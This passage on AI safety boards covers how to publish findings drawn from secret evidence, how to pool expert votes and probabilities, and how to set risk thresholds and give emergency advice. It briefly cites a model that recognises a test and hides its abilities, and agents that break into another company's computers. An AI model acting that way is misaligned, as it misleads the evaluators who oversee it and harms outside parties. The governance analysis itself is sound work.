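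Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed the change on Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the government that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result, and that the board had heard a one-sided account. Officials disputed this. The members may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the split vote suggests that the briefings didn't persuade everyone. But outsiders could not attend the intelligence briefing, so they could not judge how much weight it deserved.

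An AI developer that dislikes its board's first finding could return with a revised report and new speakers. The board should be willing to listen, since its first finding may rest on a misunderstanding. To protect itself, the board can invite some of the speakers, including at least one who defends the first finding, and ask each member who switches sides to record which new fact changed their mind.

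### Publishing conclusions when the evidence stays secret

A board that can't publish its evidence can still publish much of how it reached its conclusion. Its statement could give the question, the finding, the members' confidence in it, the model version, the kinds of evidence they read and the number of requests the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's directors and executives, and in some cases to regulators. They also want each conclusion to come with its assumptions and to lapse when these no longer hold.

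Publication can be partial. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder meant to reconcile openness with commercial secrecy and the dangers of some information. It also proposes a procedure for ruling on dangerous material. A board could also release different material at different times. It might publish a trade secret's role in its reasoning after two years and a security flaw once the developer has fixed it, but never the transcript about the pathogen.

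The board can also let readers check later that nobody has altered the evidence. It would publish a digital fingerprint of the secret file, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents and that changes if anyone edits a single character. When the developer releases the file, readers can repeat the calculation and see whether the codes match. A match proves that the file is the one the board read, but doesn't show whether the board assessed it well. To check the assessment, a second group with access, such as a government's AI institute, could examine the same material and announce whether it agrees.

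Critics can object that the public still can't check the board's conclusion. People who distrust a developer have to trust its board instead, and the developer may have chosen and paid the members. A confident statement from experts could even discourage people from asking questions. Over many years, readers could compare a board's findings with what happened, but disasters are rare enough that a careless board might look reliable for a long time.

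Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. In a pilot, Navaie looked for independent verification in ten published papers on AI alignment and found none. He coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of verified papers could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, people outside the board who doubt a result can check it only if it is published.

The objection is therefore a good reason to keep as little secret as possible. The outsiders who found the gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case needed only the written argument, and a developer can usually publish such an argument without helping anyone build a weapon or steal a model. A board could make publication a condition of its review and agree to withhold only the details that fall under one of the three reasons for secrecy. If the developer won't publish even the argument, the board should say so at the top of its finding.

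## How experts reach a joint judgement

Board members often disagree even when they have read the same evidence, and the board has to turn their opinions into one finding. The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its individual members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose eleven board members vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each is right 65 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority will then be right about 85 per cent of the time. Condorcet's theorem is that when members err independently and each is right more than half the time, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

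The weak point is the assumption that members judge independently. Suppose that half the time all eleven follow the same briefing, which is right 65 per cent of the time. On those occasions the majority is no more accurate than a single member, and its overall accuracy falls to about 75 per cent, the average of 85 per cent when members judge independently and 65 per cent when they follow the briefing. Even a board of a thousand with the same habit would be right at most 82.5 per cent of the time.

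A secret ballot prevents members from copying each other's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, votes that don't influence each other can still have common causes. People who share evidence, concepts or methods tend to make the same mistakes, and so do people sitting in the same hot, noisy room. An AI board's members may all have learned from the same few benchmarks and read the same summary by the developer.

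A shared source can also make a majority less likely to be right than a single member. If a model recognises a test and hides what it can do, the reassuring score misleads every member. When each member has only a 40 per cent chance of being right as a result, a majority of eleven will be right about 25 per cent of the time.

The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between the theorem's two conditions. Members' errors look independent only once we hold fixed everything that influenced them all, including any misleading evidence. But given misleading evidence, the members may no longer be right more often than not. Unanimity is therefore weak support for a finding if everyone relied on the same test. A board can reduce the problem by having members read raw results before any briefing, and by recording which evidence each found decisive.

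### When votes on reasons and conclusions clash

A board also has to decide what to vote on. Suppose three members agree that a model is too dangerous to release if it has both a certain capability and safeguards that would fail.

| Member | Does the model have the capability? | Would the safeguards fail? | Is it too dangerous to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
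| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a three-member board must judge a model too dangerous if two premises are both true. Members A and B accept the first premise, and A and C accept the second. Each premise has a majority, but only A accepts both. The board must therefore conclude that the model is too dangerous if it votes on the premises, but it clears the model if it votes on the conclusion, so a developer could quote whichever result it prefers.

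The philosophers List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that this problem extends beyond one example. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, treat all members equally, and settle every proposition by the same rule, based only on members' opinions about that proposition. No such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected propositions. A different voting rule therefore won't solve the problem for a board unless it drops one of these conditions.

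One of them is easier to give up if members can be ordered by their opinions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) proved that majority voting avoids the paradox if the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. This might be true of a board whose members differ only in how worried they are about AI in general. The members in the table can't be ordered this way, because B doubts one premise and C doubts the other. A board that draws members from different fields, as it should, is probably more exposed to the paradox.

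The practical choice is to treat premises and conclusions differently. The board can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion and leave the reasons to individual members. Suppose that a danger exists only if two premises are both true, and that each of three members independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise. If both premises are true, the board detects the danger 61 per cent of the time by voting on the premises and 49 per cent of the time by voting on the conclusion. If only one is true, the board raises a false alarm 17 per cent of the time by voting on the premises and 11 per cent of the time by voting on the conclusion.

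Voting on premises suits a safety board better than voting on the conclusion. It catches more real dangers, and it produces reasons that the developer can answer and the board can check later. Its main weakness is that a member who wants the model released can vote against a premise he believes.

Asking for probabilities instead of verdicts is better still. Suppose "yes" in the table means 90 per cent and "no" means 20 per cent. B and C then each see an 18 per cent chance that the model has the capability and its safeguards would fail (0.9 × 0.2), while A sees an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9). If the board has agreed to recommend restrictions whenever that chance exceeds 10 per cent, all three members favour restrictions, although B and C voted that the model was not too dangerous.

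### Combining different estimates of a risk

If members give their judgements as probabilities, the board needs a way to combine them. Suppose five members put the chance that a model would help cause a disaster at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent, and the board will recommend restrictions if the combined estimate is 10 per cent or more.

The median, or middle estimate, is 5 per cent, and the mean is 17.6 per cent. A third method converts each probability into odds, so that 20 per cent becomes 1 to 4, averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. This gives about 7.7 per cent. Only the mean leads to a restriction, so whoever chooses the method determines whether there is one.

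Each method is sensitive to different members, as small changes to the estimates show.

| Method | Original estimates | Highest falls from 60% to 20% | Lowest falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average of log-odds | 7.7% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Mean | 17.6% | 9.6% | 17.4% |

A single alarmed member can push the mean of the members' probability estimates above 10 per cent. A very confident sceptic hardly affects the mean but can more than halve the log-odds average. The median limits the influence of both, but it would also limit the influence of the only member who had read the crucial transcript.

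There are good arguments both for taking the mean of members' probabilities and for averaging their log-odds. If the board believes that each member is equally likely to have the right picture of the danger, the mean is the correct probability. Averaging log-odds makes more sense when members hold separate pieces of evidence. Ville Satopää and colleagues found that a version of it outperformed the mean in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, but tournament questions usually have a clear answer within months, and many questions about frontier models never get one.

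A board should not choose the mean just to be more cautious. The action point already reflects how much worse a missed danger is than a needless restriction, so this would count the caution twice. The charter should name one method before anyone gives an estimate, and the board should publish the individual figures with the result. If the methods give results on opposite sides of the action point, members should find out why one member said 60 per cent before they calculate any further.

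In the largest recent survey of this kind, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI and averaged their answers using the mean. For 18 of the risks, the mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10 per cent if organisations took no further precautions. The researchers call 10 per cent a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to their definitions could move some risks across it. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, where the choice between mean and median matters most.

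### Where the action point comes from

The action point doesn't have to be a round number that sounds prudent. Let F be the cost of restricting a model that turns out to be harmless, and M the cost of failing to restrict one that turns out to be dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

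p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

If a needless restriction would cost $200 million and a missed danger $1.8 billion, the action point is 200 / 2,000, or 10 per cent. If the missed danger would cost $20 billion, the action point falls to about 1 per cent, and all three ways of combining the five estimates lead to a restriction. If it would cost $600 million, the action point rises to 25 per cent, and none of the three leads to a restriction.

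The formula assumes that a restriction would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, M is halved, and the action point in the first example rises from 10 to about 18 per cent, slightly above the mean of the five estimates. Members therefore have to judge both how dangerous the model is and how well the proposed restriction would work.

Different restrictions also have different action points. Extra monitoring is a small burden, so a small risk can justify it, but only a much larger risk can justify halting development. A board that estimates the risk at 7.7 per cent might reasonably recommend monitoring but not a halt. Separate recommendations for each restriction are more useful to a developer than a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

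It isn't obvious who should supply F and M. Experts can estimate parts of both, such as how many people an engineered virus would infect. But turning deaths into a figure comparable with lost revenue is a moral and political judgement. The addressee takes the decision and is responsible for it, which is a reason to let the addressee make that judgement.

That reason is convincing when the addressee is a public authority, but much weaker when it is a developer, because the developer would bear most of F while other people would bear most of M. The developer also knows that a low estimate of M would raise the action point and let it release more models. A developer should therefore supply evidence about F, the board's specialists should estimate the physical and economic damage behind M, and a public authority should decide how to weigh F against M. Where no authority will do this, the developer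 can propose the ratio, but it should publish it before testing begins and let the board's public members object.

If the developer refuses to say how bad a missed danger or a needless delay would be, the board can still report what a release would assume about them. For example, it could write that it puts the risk at 8 per cent, and that a release would be reasonable only if a missed danger were less than about twelve times as bad as a needless delay. The developer would then have to defend that ratio, or at least be seen to ignore it.

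### The Delphi method

This arithmetic doesn't help if members' estimates are poor, and ordinary meetings often make them worse. The first speaker influences what others say, junior members defer to senior ones, and people who are unsure keep quiet. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange reasons without those pressures.

1. A facilitator sends everyone the same precise question.
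2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The facilitator returns the group's answers and reasons without names.
4. The experts revise their answers, or keep them and explain why.
5. The facilitator repeats the exchange until the answers settle, then combines them.

In one of the earliest trials, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final ones from 167 to 360. The experts had moved much closer to agreement, but nobody could check whether their final estimates were correct.

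The evidence on the accuracy of Delphi groups is moderately good. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental literature in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat the simple average of judgements from people who had not interacted in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They also usually beat ordinary discussion groups. However, many of the studies had students answer almanac questions, which are very different from the questions a board would face.

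Critics argue that the agreement is partly artificial. Fred Woudenberg concluded in 1991 that Delphi is very efficient at producing consensus, but mainly through pressure to conform, since participants can see the majority's answer even when responses are anonymous. Defenders reply that the facilitator should stop once the answers are stable, even if the experts still disagree, and should report the remaining spread. This answers the criticism only if the facilitator feeds back the experts' reasons as well as their numbers, because an expert who sees only that she is an outlier has no good reason to change her answer.

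Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. They then saw charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments and a summary, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The study shows that the wording of the question matters a lot. After a trial with six experts, the researchers raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. But they left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fitted neither level. A board should test its questions on a few outsiders before using them.

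An AI system wrote at least one of the summaries that experts saw, though they could also read the original comments. Using AI saves time, but a summary can drop arguments from the next round without anyone noticing. A board that judges AI models should have a person write the summaries, or at least check them.

Delphi is likely to matter most for biological thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that estimates of hacking risk can draw on decades of recorded incidents, but that no comparable database exists for biological attacks. Experts have to reason about attacks that haven't happened. The paper therefore recommends that panels include experts in biological weapons and biodefence as well as people who can interpret benchmark scores, and that they train members to give calibrated probabilities.

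### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds group discussion to Delphi. Each expert first studies the material and makes a private estimate. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses the differences. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these second estimates.

For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the extremes separately is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the protocol to AI. In its version, experts see the median between rounds, so that one extreme answer doesn't distort the discussion, and they don't have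 to agree or even change their minds.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 participants into eight groups and later compared the estimates with what happened. Combining estimates after discussion improved them. This is encouraging, though ecologists had years of reef measurements to work from.

An early use on AI went less smoothly. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI model's help. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25 per cent. For each of five hacking puzzles, the experts then estimated the chance if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours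 to solve these puzzles.

The researchers invited 20 people. Seven answered every question, but the researchers removed the answers of two who had misunderstood what was being asked. The experts had worked in two groups, which drew opposite conclusions. One reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other reasoned that real malware is messier than puzzles, so the model would add little.

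Five people can't establish how much AI helps criminals, but the split between the groups shows that a single meeting can hide disagreement. If the researchers had put everyone in one room, the experts might well have settled on whichever argument someone made first, and the report would have recorded a consensus. A board of twelve could copy the design by discussing a difficult case in two groups of six before it meets as a whole.

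A larger follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), recruited nine of the 43 experts approached. To assess one type of ransomware attack fully, each expert would have had to give 50 sets of estimates with reasons, in two rounds, which takes weeks or months. The researchers reduced the workload by leaving out the steps that attackers usually complete without AI.

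Some experts still made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer however capable the model was. An expert whose answer is far from the rest of the group's has reason to be less certain and to give a wider range, but the experts differed in how much they did this. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Facilitators should therefore check answers for mistakes before combining them, and ask confident outliers what they know that the others don't.

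Because experts are slow and expensive, the same researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, answer as a panel of five invented cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The invented experts also agreed with one another more than the real ones did. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies such panels more systematically.

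Simulated panels, in which one model plays several experts, could help a board find gaps in a question before its members spend time on it. They shouldn't count as extra votes, because five characters played by one model share nearly all its errors, and that model may resemble the one under review. This is close to the worst case for Condorcet's jury theorem, in which all voters make the same errors and a majority is no more accurate than a single voter.

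### Cooke's performance weighting

In Delphi and IDEA, experts normally get equal weight regardless of how good their judgement is. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed measuring the quality of their judgement first. In his method, experts answer seed questions from their own field whose answers the facilitator already knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time.

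The facilitator then calculates two scores. Calibration measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as it should. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, since a very wide range is almost certain to contain the truth. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight. The facilitator uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

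An expert's calibration affects her influence much more than the narrowness of her ranges. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find the true answer outside her ranges about twice. If it falls outside ten times, five above and five below, and the other ten true answers are split evenly above and below her medians, her calibration score is about 0.0001, where 1 is perfect. She will then have almost no influence, however narrow her ranges are.

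Cooke and Abigail Colson re-examined 33 professional studies in 2017. They calculated performance weights from most of the seed questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and information. The performance-weighted answers were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but they scored higher because their ranges were much narrower.

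Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that performance weights look good mainly because researchers test them on the same questions that produced them, and that their advantage largely disappears on new ones. Cooke and his colleagues replied that Clemen's test, which left out one question at a time, was biased against the method. The 2017 analysis partly addresses Clemen's objection, but Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method, and all the test questions still came from the same studies.

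The harder objection for an AI board is that good seed questions are scarce. A member who accurately predicts last year's benchmark scores may be no better at judging whether a novice could make a virus. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and identified unreliable experts using a modest number of questions. But its experts were language models answering questions with known answers, which is an easier case than an AI board would face.

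A board could make its own seed questions from tests that the developer has run but members haven't seen. Each member would predict the scores before the board opened the results. After two years the board would know which members are overconfident about which subjects. Those records would still be too short to determine votes, because a few dozen predictions don't reliably separate skill from luck, but they would be a good reason to question a member whose confident predictions are often wrong.

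### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Groups of experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Late in 2025 it asked the panel to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

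A reader commented under the institute's post that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looks. Even so, a result that the median expert expected in five years came within months. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

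The median also hides much disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

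Board members who expect a capability in 2030 may fail to ask in 2026 for safeguards against it. A board should therefore start its reviews when a test result reaches an agreed level, rather than on the date by which members expect the capability. Members who forecast a date should also say what they would expect to see a year before it, so that they notice quickly if they are wrong.

Experts have underestimated benchmark scores, but they could easily overestimate the harm that models will cause. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme harm than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be unusually worried. Recent news can add to this error. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. After the attack on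 Hugging Face, for example, a board might concentrate on runaway agents and neglect less dramatic risks. Members should estimate capability and harm separately, and adjust each estimate only for past errors in estimates of the same kind.

### Dissents and secret ballots

When members still disagree after two rounds, the board should publish the disagreement, including any minority opinion, so that the addressee can see which part of the finding is less certain. The British public inquiry into COVID-19 found in 2024 that groupthink had often weakened the scientific advice ministers received before the pandemic, and that advisers had too little freedom to dissent.

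To be useful, a dissent has to be more specific than "I remain concerned." A dissenter should name the premise she rejects, give her own probability, and describe a test result that would change her mind, so that the developer can run the test. If three members dissent for different reasons, they should write separately, since a joint text would probably keep only what they have in common.

A summary can omit dissent that the full report includes. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Forecasting Research Institute's short account of one panel forecast differs greatly from its full report. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people describe them. A board can avoid such disputes with little effort by always putting the spread of members' estimates beside the headline figure.

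The arguments for and against secret ballots are more evenly balanced. Secret ballots protect members who fear the developer, a future employer or the most eminent person in the room. Open ballots let outsiders see whether members with ties to the developer vote differently, and let the board build a record of who was right.

Members of the FDA's committees used to vote one after another, so the later ones knew how the earlier ones had voted. In the late 2000s the agency switched to simultaneous voting, after which each member's vote is announced and members explain their reasons. This is a workable compromise because members can't copy each other's votes but still have to justify their own.

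Members of an AI board could submit their estimates privately, with only the board's staff knowing whose they were until everyone had finished. The board would then reveal the names internally so that members could question one another. It would publish the figures without names unless a member chose to sign, because a young researcher could lose a job over a named finding against a developer. The staff would keep the full record and compare it with later events.

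### Advice in an emergency

Two rounds of private estimates take days at best, but some decisions are needed sooner. If a developer discovers that its agents have broken into another company's computers, it needs advice within hours. Without a procedure for urgent cases, the chair will probably call the two or three members he trusts most, who are also likely to agree with him.

A rota would work better. Three members from different fields would be on call at any time, with access already approved, and either the developer or any two board members could summon them. Each would write down a probability and a recommendation before the call began. This takes five minutes and preserves the most valuable part of IDEA, that people commit to a judgement before they hear anyone else's.

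If each member is right 65 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for a majority of the full group of eleven. Three members acting alone should therefore recommend only steps that the developer can reverse, such as stopping the agents, cutting their internet access or suspending a release.

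The action point for such steps is low. If a two-day pause costs $5 million and a missed danger would cost $1 billion, the pause is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds about 0.5 per cent. The three members can therefore justify a pause unless they can put the risk below that level, which they will rarely be able to do in the first hours of a real incident.

Emergency advice should expire, perhaps after seven days, unless the full board renews it. Otherwise a hasty restriction could last for months because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it. The same limit should apply to advice that it is safe to continue. If the three members advise on Saturday that the agents can keep running, the developer shouldn't still rely on that advice a month later, when the logs have arrived and nine other members have had time to read them.
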